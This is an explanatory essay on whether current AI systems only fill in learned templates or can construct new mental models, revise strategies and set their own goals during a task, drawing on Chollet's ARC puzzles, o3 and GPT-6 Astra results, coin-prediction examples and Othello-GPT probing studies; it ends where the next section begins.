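# Whether current AI systems form new mental models or set their own goals during a task

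## What are a template, a mental model and a goal of one's own?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They produce text, and with suitable software around them they also write code, play games and carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers disagree about what happens when such a system is given a problem unlike those in its training. Some hold that it only picks a solution pattern learned in training and fills in the details. Others hold that it sometimes forms a new mental model of the problem, changes its approach partway through, or even adopts a goal that nobody gave it.

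Much of this disagreement comes from words with several meanings. "Model" can mean the trained program or a picture of the world that the program may contain. "Learning" can mean a lasting change to the program, or only a change in the text it is working from. People use "goal" for many things, from an instruction to a whim.

### How training works, and what can change afterwards

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection between units. In the first stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. An algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers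 repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, developers train the network further on examples chosen for a purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human ratings or, for mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the answer.

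After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, for practical reasons. Changing them takes a separate, intensive computation and some signal of what the right output would have been, which ordinary use rarely provides. The same set of weights also serves many users at once, and the developer has tested only that set.

The activations and the context still change during a task. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as an input passes through its layers. They change fastest and differ for every input. The context is the text and other input that the model can draw on while it works. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists standing instructions, tools, outside data and the message history as parts of it. Each token that the model writes also joins the context before the network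 computes the next one, so a model that writes out intermediate steps can use them later. The text that it writes on the way to an answer is its reasoning trace.

The harness, sometimes called "scaffolding", is the software around the model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The harness in *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) keeps the history of a session and sends the model either the raw context or a shortened version. Information can also be stored in files outside the context. Anthropic's *Building agents for financial services* describes a tool that lets the company's model Claude create, read, update and delete files in a separate directory, so that notes from one conversation are available in the next. A system with frozen weights can therefore accumulate a good deal of information during a task, much as a person with no long-term memory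 could by keeping a diary.

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its context, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a user lists four invented verbs with their past tenses, all formed by doubling the first syllable, and asks for the past tense of a fifth. If the model can answer correctly only because of the examples, that is in-context learning. The term applies whether the model recognised a pattern it already had, since many human languages double syllables, or worked the pattern out from the four verbs.

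### Mental models and world models

The best-known early account of mental models comes from the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) breaks reasoning into three steps. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will hold translates the loads and beams into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the steel, all without having to build the bridge. Craik thought that machines could do the same. His main example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to add up oscillations of different frequencies and give the height of the tide. The device is a model because it shares the "relation-structure" of the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter, even though it looks nothing like the sea.

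On Craik's account, an organism with a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and act on the best one. Craik also remarked that paper lets people carry out calculations too long to do in their heads. AI systems do much of their work in writing, so their model of a problem might be in their activations or in their notes.

More than 25 years later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and others developed a separate theory, which began as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. According to Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, Craik believed that people anticipate events with models but reason by verbal rules, whereas the later theory holds that people reason with models too. A listener builds a small model of the situation described, matching its structure as far as possible,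 and draws conclusions from the model. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives a simple example. "A is left of B" and "B is right of C" fit both the arrangement A, C, B and the arrangement C, A, B. Someone who stops after building one of these will confidently draw a false conclusion about the order of A and C, while someone who builds both can see that the statements don't settle it.

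Psychologists of this school care about how people form and discard mental models. *What are mental models?*, an introduction to the theory, argues that network representations are not mental models, partly because their structure is typically fixed in advance, whereas people "continuously build, revise, and abandon" theirs. Whether present AI systems differ from people in this way is a central question in the dispute.

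In machine learning the usual term is "world model", and its modern use owes much to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes a three-part program that plays a car-racing game. The first part compressed each image of the track into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. The second predicted the next list from the current one, the driver's action $a_t$ and a running memory of earlier steps $h_t$, by estimating $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$. The third, which was very small, chose the actions. Training fixed the weights of all three parts, and only the numbers passing through them changed during a race, so the program had a world model but did not form a new kind of model while driving.

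The term has since broadened. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses "world model" for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu distinguishes this from a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action given the task and the history so far. A player may have good habits for every position without being able to predict what a move would lead to, though Zhu adds that choosing well often requires some implicit grasp of the environment.

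Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set a less demanding standard in that they do not require predictions about actions. It is enough that a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's activations, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan from the network that steers it. Their standard is more demanding in that correct answers alone are not enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

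Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, due to the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that helps to place these uses. A lookup table gives only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a full simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. In the dispute about AI, the relevant sense of "mental model" is towards the upper end of this scale. It means an internal or written representation of how an environment works that predicts the results of an action.

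Having a mental model is different from forming one during a task. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "world model induction" to mean inferring and revising a model by interacting with a new environment. They also distinguish an instance model, such as a person's mental map of New York, from the abstract models that help build it, such as a general understanding of physics that is also useful in other cities.

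### Selection, fitting and construction

Suppose a guest at a friend's house finds a chequered board and a box of round black and white pieces. The host agrees to play but will not explain the rules. His only response to her moves is to put back any piece she moves illegally. The guest knows chess, draughts (checkers) and a few other games.

In the easiest case, the pieces move diagonally forward and capture by jumping. After some turns she recognises ordinary draughts and plays on from memory. She has learned which game she is playing but nothing new about draughts. This is selection, which means choosing a solution one already knows.

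Suppose instead that the host plays a version in which pieces can also capture backwards, and a piece that reaches the far side can then move any distance along a diagonal, as in Russian draughts. The guest has never played this version, but she knows that versions of draughts differ in these ways, so she watches for the differences and adjusts. She is fitting a model, which means setting the free values of a stored kind of model to suit the case at hand. A template here is a stored pattern of solution with open slots for such values. Filling the slots is useful because she can now predict the moves of a game that was new to her an hour ago.

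The host now plays Lines of Action, a game from the 1960s that uses the same board and pieces. A piece moves in a straight line, exactly as many squares as there are pieces of either colour on that line. The guest thinks her piece moves like a rook, until she finds that it can move three squares but not two or four. A turn later, the same piece can move only two. No setting of draughts or chess produces this. If she works out the rule, she does so by combining things she understood separately (lines, counting and the length of a move) into a model of a kind of game that is new to her. Building a new kind of model out of simpler parts in this way is called construction. The claim that AI systems only fill in templates implies that they don't construct models.

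Whether a player fits a template or constructs a new model depends partly on what games they already know. Someone who has met other games in which crowding governs movement might learn Lines of Action by fitting a template, yet make the same moves and ask the host the same questions as someone who constructs a model. The distinction also depends on how broadly one describes the stored template. If a template could be as broad as "any game that a person could describe", every case would count as fitting and none as construction, so the distinction is useful only when the template is fairly specific and has few slots.

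The difficulty has a mathematical counterpart in the scheme of Ying and colleagues, who treat learning as the updating of beliefs. Write $e$ for the observations, $\Omega_1$ for the instance model and $\Omega_2$ for the abstract knowledge above it. Leaving out the higher levels, the credibility of a model after the evidence is proportional to

$$P(e \mid \Omega_1)\,P(\Omega_1 \mid \Omega_2).$$

The first factor measures how well the instance model explains what the player saw, and the second measures how plausible that model was given what she already knew. In fitting, her abstract knowledge already gives her a short list of variants, and she uses a few observations to choose among them. In construction, she has no such list. Either the right model has a tiny prior probability among a vast number of possible combinations, and she needs some way to find it, or her abstract knowledge itself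 has to change. The three grades are therefore points on a scale, though draughts and Lines of Action are far enough apart on it to distinguish for most purposes.

### Four kinds of goal, and a change of strategy

In Lines of Action, a player wins by joining all their pieces into one connected group. If the host tells the guest this at the start, she has a given goal, which is one stated in the instructions. If he says only "I've won" at the end of each game, she may work out the aim from the final positions. It is then an inferred goal, because someone else set it without telling her. Ying and colleagues want test games in which the objective, as well as the rules, may be hidden in this way. In Zhu's formal scheme, by contrast, the system receives its task and has to infer only what the environment is like. Everyday requests to a chatbot mix given and inferred goals, since a user who asks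 it to fix one fault in a program presumably also wants the rest of the program to keep working.

Once the guest knows the aim, she will form other aims that serve it. She moves her pieces towards the centre because they have less far to travel from there. She may also make an odd move to see whether the host puts the piece back. Both are sub-goals, aims she picks as means to an end she already has. A sub-goal can be ingenious and can surprise the person who set the task, but it remains a sub-goal as long as she would drop it once it stopped helping.

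Finally, suppose she starts to arrange her pieces in a ring. The host has not asked for one, the rules don't reward it, and she loses the game because of it. She continues because she now wants to make a ring. This is a self-set goal, one that is neither given nor inferred and does not serve another goal that is. An onlooker could easily misjudge this, because she would make the same moves if the ring were a sub-goal, meant to irritate the host into explaining the rules. The difference would show only when circumstances changed, for instance if the host explained the rules and she still went on with the ring.

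Strategy revision means replacing one approach with a different one, during the task and because of something observed. The goal can stay the same. For example, the guest begins, from habit, by capturing as many pieces as she can. She then notices that the host, with fewer pieces left to join, finishes sooner, so she stops capturing and starts to block his lines. Capturing with a different piece would not count as revision, because the approach would be the same. Following a plan to capture for ten moves and then gather would not count either, because she would have decided on the change beforehand. A switch out of boredom would not count because it would not be a response to something she observed.

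### Why the four questions come apart

A person can learn a new rule, form a new kind of model, change strategy or adopt a new aim without doing the other three. All four may well happen during an evening with an unfamiliar game, which makes them easy to mistake for one ability.

The guest who finds out that her draughts pieces can capture backwards has learned a rule, but she has not built a new kind of mental model. She may keep playing in the same style and with the same goal.

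A person can form a new kind of mental model without learning any new rules. A player who has known the rules of Lines of Action for years might begin to picture each side as a crowd with a centre of gravity, and to estimate from the distances how many moves each side still needs to win. She now represents the position differently, and the new representation lets her make predictions that the old one did not. A spectator with no strategy to revise and no side to support could form the same model.

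A change of strategy may rely entirely on existing plans. For example, an experienced draughts player who sees her attack on the left fail may switch to a defensive plan she has used a hundred times. She has selected a different strategy, but her model of the game and her goal are the same.

Someone who knows draughts thoroughly can also start a game intending to leave a symmetrical pattern on the board, whether she wins or loses. She has set her own goal, even though she learns no rule, builds no mental model and follows one plan throughout.

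## What is the case that AI systems only fill in templates?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software for neural networks, puts the case in terms of computer programs. In the 2024 podcast interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that people use the word "reasoning" for two different abilities. One is recognising a familiar kind of problem and running a stored procedure with the new values. The other is assembling a new procedure on the spot from pieces of old ones. A pupil who has learned how to solve $ax + b = c$ uses the first ability, while a pupil who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide needs the second to work out how to isolate $x$. Chollet thought that language models had the first ability but hardly any of the second.

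In an October 2023 remark, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, Chollet compared a language model to a database of millions of programs, and a prompt to a search query. He used "program" to mean any procedure that turns an input into an output. The database has no gaps between its entries, so a slightly reworded prompt leads to a neighbouring program that does nearly the same thing. A model can therefore handle cases that lie between those in its training data, but Chollet expected it to fail on cases outside that range.

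Chollet had designed a test on which stored programs would be of little use. Each puzzle in ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of small grids of symbols. The solver works out what change turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then makes the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules need only ideas that a small child has, such as counting, symmetry and what makes something an object. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%, and language models did far worse. The models could read the grids, since a model that had trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them. Each solution could also be written as a very short computer program. Chollet concluded that the models could not write that program themselves when the puzzle was new.

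Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *A Bear Case* (2025) that newer models just have "bigger sets of templates", which make them useful for a few more tasks. In his view, a model can do a scattered set of tasks and close variations on them, so it may do one task but fail at a similar one that any person who could do the first could also do. He thinks this problem gets worse in long projects, because accurately describing the work in terms of the original templates becomes more and more complicated, and the system loses track of the project. He says people may also start with a stored template, but they turn it into a new abstract model and keep refining it until it fits.

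A later essay with a similar outlook, *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, compares language models to sleepwalkers because they respond to a blend of superficially similar problems from training rather than the one they were given. One of its examples is that models give wrong answers to altered versions of the old riddle in which a surgeon says "I can't operate on him, he's my son!" The author estimates a chance of about 80% that language models will neither reach general intelligence nor automate their own development.

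Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, compares what a model learns in training to a map. In his view, the model can later move around within the map but cannot redraw it. He accepts that models can reach conclusions from new information, having measured how networks carry out Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in light of evidence. But he thinks they lack the ability to make a new map, which a model trained only on pre-1915 physics would need to arrive at general relativity. He thinks inventing a goal would require the same ability.

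*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that AI systems depend on engineers to direct their learning. A toddler with a new toy may play with it at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what else it could do, and she switches between these on her own. For an AI system, engineers collect the data, design the rewards and decide the order of the training stages. Once in use, the system learns "essentially *nothing*", and if it does not suit its surroundings, experts have to build a new one. Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller decides which to use.

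### The argument in four premises

These positions fit together into a single argument.

1. Training leaves a network with a large stock of templates and the ability to blend neighbouring ones.
2. While people use the system its weights stay fixed, so it can select from this stock and fit what it selects, but it cannot add a new kind of model.
3. Some problems demand a new kind of model, because no stored template fits them, whatever values go into its slots.
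4. Goals and strategies come from the same stock or from the instructions, so a system that cannot construct a model cannot devise a goal or a strategy either.

If these premises are right, a current AI system will either fail at a problem that demands a new model or force it into the nearest template, and it will never pursue a goal of its own. Chollet's case rests on only the first three premises. He compares intelligence to finding a path through unknown country once you have set a goal, and he leaves open where the goal comes from. The premise about goals is mainly Misra's, with some support from Dupoux and colleagues.

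### Does training store only templates?

A network has far too few weights to store every case it meets, so training has to compress what it stores. Patel gave the example of grokking, in which a network learning to add numbers on a clock face first memorises the sums in its training data. With much more training, it starts to get sums right that it has never seen. Chollet agreed that this is real generalisation and explained it by the principle that the shortest program that fits the data tends to generalise best. He added that because models have to save space, they mostly store reusable pieces of programs and express each new program in terms of pieces they already have.

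That is a large concession, because composing requires reusable pieces. But according to Chollet, the composing happened during training, when an algorithm could still change the weights, and the set of pieces is fixed by the time anyone uses the model.

Chollet's evidence that models store many narrow programs was the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. He said that models could handle a shift of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed with nine, which is no harder. A model that had stored the general method as a template could fill in any number, so the failure suggests that the models had memorised a few separate cases, which is even narrower than storing a template. But a model that handled every shift would still only be filling in a template, so success at the cipher would not count against the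 template view. Chollet's example is therefore good evidence of what some models had stored in 2024, but it has no bearing on whether a model could construct something it had not stored.

### What can change while the weights stay fixed

The step from fixed weights to a closed stock looks obvious, but it does not follow. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $c_t$ for the context at step $t$. The model's output is

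$$y_t = f_\theta(c_t),$$

and the context then grows to $c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is whatever comes back from the user or the environment. The weights $\theta$ never change. The behaviour can change a great deal, because the function has something different to work on at every step. When Chollet told Patel that a model in ordinary use is frozen and that its state does not adapt to the task, he was right about the weights and wrong about the activations and the context.

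A fixed procedure can even be a procedure for learning. Statisticians have a standard procedure for drawing the best straight line through a set of points. The procedure is always the same, but the line depends entirely on the points, so the procedure can return lines that nobody stored in it. A network whose weights contained such a procedure could learn a new line from every new context.

The same example supports part of the premise, since the recipe will return a straight line even if the points lie on a circle. A fixed learning procedure can restrict the kinds of model a system can learn, and this is the most charitable reading of Misra's map. But not everything fixed is restricted in this way. A computer processor's circuits do not change, yet it will run any program loaded into its memory. Defending the premise therefore requires showing that a language model's weights are more like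 the recipe than the processor, not just that they are fixed.

Chollet had some evidence for this from Jack Cole's work on the ARC puzzles. Cole scored 35% with a model of only 240 million weights. He first trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then retrained a version of it on each test puzzle before it answered. Chollet said that scores fell to 1 or 2% without that retraining. Changing this model's weights therefore let it solve puzzles that it could not solve from the examples in its context alone. But it was far smaller than the leading models of the time, and a larger model may make better use of its context.

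A more recent comparison, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, comes from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests. It describes how Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, played unfamiliar games with two harnesses. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At the same reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the first harness and 98.6% with the second. The weights were the same, so the difference came from what the system could retain in its context during the task. The scores do not show whether that context contained a new mental model or an old one that fit the game well.

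Part of the dispute is about how long learning has to last. Dupoux and colleagues want systems that keep learning from experience throughout their use, and a context that is lost at the end of a session does not provide that. But the lack of lasting learning does not rule out forming new mental models during a task. Someone who had to relearn draughts every evening would have a serious disability, but she might still form a good model of the game each time.

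Weights do not have to stay fixed, either. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports November 2026 claims by Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his collaborators that Astra repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights, which raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold. Astra also wrote the weights of a Go-playing program directly. Both models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and it did not edit its own weights. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who had no part in the work, thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included similar experiments by people, which is a plausible template explanation.

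### How o3 changed Chollet's account

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, scored 75.7% on a set of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. Chollet explains these results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

He still held that the older models memorise programs, fetch them and apply them. To adapt to something new, he wrote, a system needs a stock of reusable programs and the ability to recombine them into a program for the task in hand. Language models had plenty of programs but had long lacked the ability to recombine them, which o3 had.

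Chollet guessed that o3 searches during the task by writing many candidate reasoning traces, each describing steps that might turn the input grid into the output grid. He suggested that some kind of evaluator steers the search away from poor candidates, and that the system backtracks when a line of reasoning fails. On this view, each trace is a program written in ordinary language for one puzzle and carried out by the model. The search would explain why a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

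The o3 result is consistent with Chollet's theory, since he had already allowed that a language model might compose programs if it were part of a search process. But he had also told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" of a language model reaching 80% on ARC within a year, and o3 passed that score before the year was out.

o3 poses a serious problem for the premise about fixed weights. If Chollet is right about how o3 works, the system composed a new program that existed only in its reasoning trace, without any change to its weights. If he is wrong about the search, and o3 wrote one long trace without an outside evaluator, the language model composed the program by itself, which would be stronger evidence against the template view.

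The result has some weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested one without that training. Chollet had told Patel that he wanted to see a high score from a model not explicitly trained to anticipate the test, so o3 fell somewhat short of his standard. It also failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that are easy for people, even with the larger amount of computation.

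Chollet saw two further limits in o3. Its programs were in ordinary language, so it could not simply execute them and check the results against the task. Another model had to judge them, and it could misjudge them in unfamiliar situations. The system also depended on reasoning traces from human experts, whereas the game-playing system AlphaZero could learn a board game on its own. In January 2025, in another remark that Willison reproduces, Chollet described a pass on ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of "non-zero fluid intelligence". He meant that the system has at least some ability to cope with the unfamiliar, though a pass gives little indication of how much.

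ARC Prize went further in its September 2026 analysis of Astra, crediting the model with turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, in a shorthand that Astra devised as it played. It also considers that Astra has met the challenge of efficiently building models of cause and effect in games with fixed rules and definite goals. Chollet reviewed the analysis before publication, but it is the foundation's statement, not his own. Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often as a critic of language models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he also accepts that Astra creates and manipulates such models, and he regards the robustness of this ability as the key open question.

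Older remarks by Chollet still circulate as though they were new. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, an October 2026 article by Afifi-Sabet, presents Chollet's view that language models are a dead end on the way to general intelligence. The quotation comes from the podcast with Patel, which predates o3.

### How often does a problem demand a new model?

Patel asked Chollet how soon a boss would notice if a language model that could only fetch templates secretly took over an office programmer's job. Chollet said probably on the first day, because everyone meets new situations all the time. He said a self-driving car that works in the San Francisco area would fail in London, where people drive on the left. He argued that however many tasks a system trains on, they make up practically none of the possible tasks, and the world keeps changing. In his view, people evolved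 intelligence because their surroundings were too unpredictable for the fixed programs that insects can live by.

He also granted that fetching alone could automate almost any work that stays the same. He thought that human thinking always mixes fetching with constructing models. Even someone proving a theorem relies heavily on memories of other proofs. So the premise is only that some problems require construction.

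Whether a problem requires a new idea also depends on who is solving it. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* makes this point about mathematics. A mathematician can keep only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only so much in a lifetime, so she often has to invent something. A model with a vastly broader memory may instead recall an obscure theorem that suits the problem exactly. The essay concludes that language models might automate formal mathematics without having any new ideas.

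A model may solve a problem by selecting from memory when a person could solve it only by construction, so a good deal of the apparent evidence against the template view does not refute it. The same point weakens the view's premise, because if a broad enough memory can replace construction in mathematics, proponents need to explain where memory stops being enough. Chollet argues that it stops being enough wherever the world changes faster than the training data.

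### Where do goals and strategies come from?

The premise about goals and strategies is too strong, because a change of strategy, like the draughts player's switch to a familiar defence, does not require a new model. A system with a hundred stored strategies and some way to detect failure could switch between them during a task. Ruthenis reports that game-playing agents get stuck in loops and escape only by accident, which is evidence about the agents of early 2025 but does not follow from the template view.

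The case is harder to make for goals. Dupoux and colleagues point out that engineers design the rewards in standard machine learning, which supports the case. But they also describe systems that generate rewards internally, from curiosity or novelty, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. A system rewarded for novelty will seek out situations that nobody specified in advance.

A defender of the premise would answer that the designers chose the reward, so everything the system seeks is a sub-goal that serves it. But people's curiosity came from evolution. By the same reasoning, the guest who arranges her pieces in a ring for its own sake would only be serving an end that came from evolution, and nobody would ever set their own goals. If the distant origin of a motive does not settle the question for people, it cannot settle it for machines. A better test for both is whether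 they keep pursuing an aim after it stops being useful.

Misra needs a separate argument for linking goals to models, since the draughts player who wanted to leave a symmetrical pattern didn't need a new model to want that. A system that only fills in templates might also adopt a familiar goal that nobody had given it. His claim is more convincing for goals that require a new concept. For example, nobody could have set out to measure how the Sun curves space-time before general relativity.

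### If a template can hold any program

Patel's best counterexample was Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate into a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after its developers put a dictionary and a grammar book for that language into its context. Patel asked whether the model had learned something new. Chollet replied that it must have found the template it needed in its vast training data. He may have been right, since languages have a lot in common. But he did not say what the template was, and a sceptic could give the same reply to any success.

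Taken to its limit, this reply makes the claim true of every possible learner, so the claim can't identify something that AI systems lack. A template could consist of instructions to watch what happens, write a program that would have produced it, run the program, and correct it wherever its predictions fail. Any program can go into this template's single slot, so a system that had stored only this template could, with enough memory and time, model any environment that a computer can simulate, including Lines of Action. Everything the system did would count as filling in a template, and so would everything people do, if they are born with some general method of learning.

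The best reply is that being able to express a solution is different from being able to find it. Suppose that a solution combines $k$ parts from a stock of $b$. A blind search may have to go through

$$b^k$$

combinations. With 100 parts to choose from, a solution made of three parts takes at most a million attempts, and one made of ten parts takes up to $10^{20}$. Someone with a good sense of which parts belong together needs far fewer. According to ARC Prize, simple programs that worked through the possibilities could reach up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years before o3, so even blind search can go a long way when the solutions are short.

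Ruthenis's claim is already about efficiency. He compares using templates to filling in a curved outline with paper cut-outs, where a person would colour it in with a pencil. Enough cut-outs can match the outline as closely as anyone likes, but he objects that complicated shapes need enormously more of them. He suggested that progress by this route might run out at around the level of GPT-4. The o3 result counts against that suggestion, since GPT-4 scored close to zero on the same test, but it does not refute his claim that templates are less efficient.

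The testable form of the template view is a claim about reach and efficiency. Reach is how far a problem can be from anything in training before the system fails. Efficiency is how many examples and attempts, and how much computation, the system needs compared with a person. A system can use little of one resource and a lot of another, so a claim that AI systems are inefficient has to specify the resource. In each ARC puzzle, o3 saw the same few example grids that a person would, but by ARC Prize's later estimate, its more expensive runs used about $4,560 of computation per puzzle for work that a person would do for about $5. In its unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

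The prediction also has to come before the result. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* expects that any particular failure may disappear in the next generation of models but that failures of the same kind will persist, and it admits that it has no precise definition of "innovation". A success would therefore remove one example of failure without counting against the claim. Chollet and Patel were more exact. Before o3 appeared, they had discussed a particular set of puzzles, a score of 80%, and the kind of training that would make such a score less impressive.

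## What evidence would tell a retrieved template from a new model?

A forecast like Chollet's, however exact, is about a score, and very different procedures can produce the same score. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, each deep enough for 1,000 discs, until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full. Anyone who graded it on legal moves would wrongly conclude that it had mastered the rules.

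Language models have more going on inside than that, but the difficulty is the same. If selection, fitting and construction could all lead to the right answer, researchers can't tell from the answer which one the system used. They need situations in which the three would give different results, and the simplest uses a coin.

### Three stored coins

Suppose a system has to predict the flips of a coin, and its stock holds three models, with chances of heads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The real coin lands heads 65% of the time. Before each flip the system gives a probability to heads and a probability to tails. Its loss on that flip is

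$$\ell = -\ln(\text{the probability it gave to the side that came up}).$$

The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm. A system that was certain and right loses nothing. One that gave the outcome a probability of 50% loses $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, and one that gave it 1% loses about 4.6. Some loss is unavoidable, since even someone who knew this coin perfectly would lose 0.647 nats per flip on average. The interesting quantity is the excess over that. For a system that always gives heads the probability $q$, the average excess is

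$$0.65\ln\frac{0.65}{q} + 0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{1-q}.$$

This comes to 0.046 nats for the stored coin at 0.5, 0.061 for the coin at 0.8 and 0.477 for the coin at 0.2. A system that can only select will therefore settle on 0.5. The evidence favours 0.5 over 0.8 by only 0.015 nats per flip, so it takes about 300 flips to reach odds of 100 to 1. From then on, the system loses an extra 0.046 nats on every flip.

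A system that can fit does better. It sets the chance of heads to the proportion of heads so far, with a small correction to avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. After $n$ flips, the squared error of that estimate averages $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true chance. For small errors the excess loss is the squared error divided by $2p(1-p)$, so on average it is about

$$\frac{1}{2n}.$$

After 10 flips, the fitting system's extra loss is 0.05 nats per flip, no better than selection. After 100 flips it is 0.005, and it keeps shrinking. Over the first 1,000 flips, the fitting system loses fewer than 4 extra nats in total, while a system that used the 0.5 coin throughout loses about 46.

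A selecting system could get exactly 0.65 by averaging its coins at 0.5 and 0.8, but only if it were free to choose the proportions. The proportion is then a slot to fill, so blending neighbouring templates already involves some fitting.

Now replace the coin with a device that strictly alternates heads and tails. A memoryless model, which gives heads the same probability $q$ every time, loses on average

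$$-\tfrac12\ln q - \tfrac12\ln(1-q),$$

which is never less than 0.693 nats. Fitting cannot help, because no value of $q$ describes alternation. A model that remembers the last flip and predicts the opposite loses almost nothing after a few flips. For a system that has stored only coins, getting to that model takes construction. If the stock already contained "the next flip depends on the last one, with some chance of switching", the system would only have to fill in the chance.

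A predictor that misses the alternating device's pattern loses 0.693 nats per flip, and so does the best possible predictor of a fair coin. If a system's loss levels off at 0.693, an observer cannot tell from that number alone whether the system has learned everything there is to learn or missed the pattern completely.

### Five tests

The coins suggest five things to check.

1. *Does the error keep falling?* Selection gets stuck at a fixed excess loss, while fitting keeps improving.
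2. *Does the system predict cases it has not seen?* Memorising the first 100 flips is no help with the next one.
3. *Does it cope when someone alters the rules?* If the device starts to show each side twice in a row, a system with a model of it can change one part of that model. A system with a memorised string has to start again.
4. *Does it drop a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted?* A fair coin alternates strictly for 20 flips about once in 500,000 attempts, so after 20 such flips a system should have stopped predicting a fair coin.
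5. *Does its behaviour change when researchers change its internal representation?* If some activation records the last flip, reversing it should reverse the prediction.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known results on unseen cases and internal representations come from Othello-GPT, a small network that *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a string of up to 60 symbols. The data did not include the rules or state which squares were next to each other.

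In games outside its training data, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then looked for the board in the network's activations by training probes, small programs that read a fact from activations, to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, against roughly 26% when they probed an untrained copy of the network. Simpler, linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, which suggested that the network represented the board in a complicated way. However, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in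 World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation by labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by its colour. A negative result from a probe may just mean that the researchers described the world differently from how the network represents it.

Even if a probe finds information in a network, the network may never use it. So Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These impossible positions are the best evidence in the study because no game in the training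 data leads to them, so the network cannot have looked up the answer.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

### Taxi routes with detours

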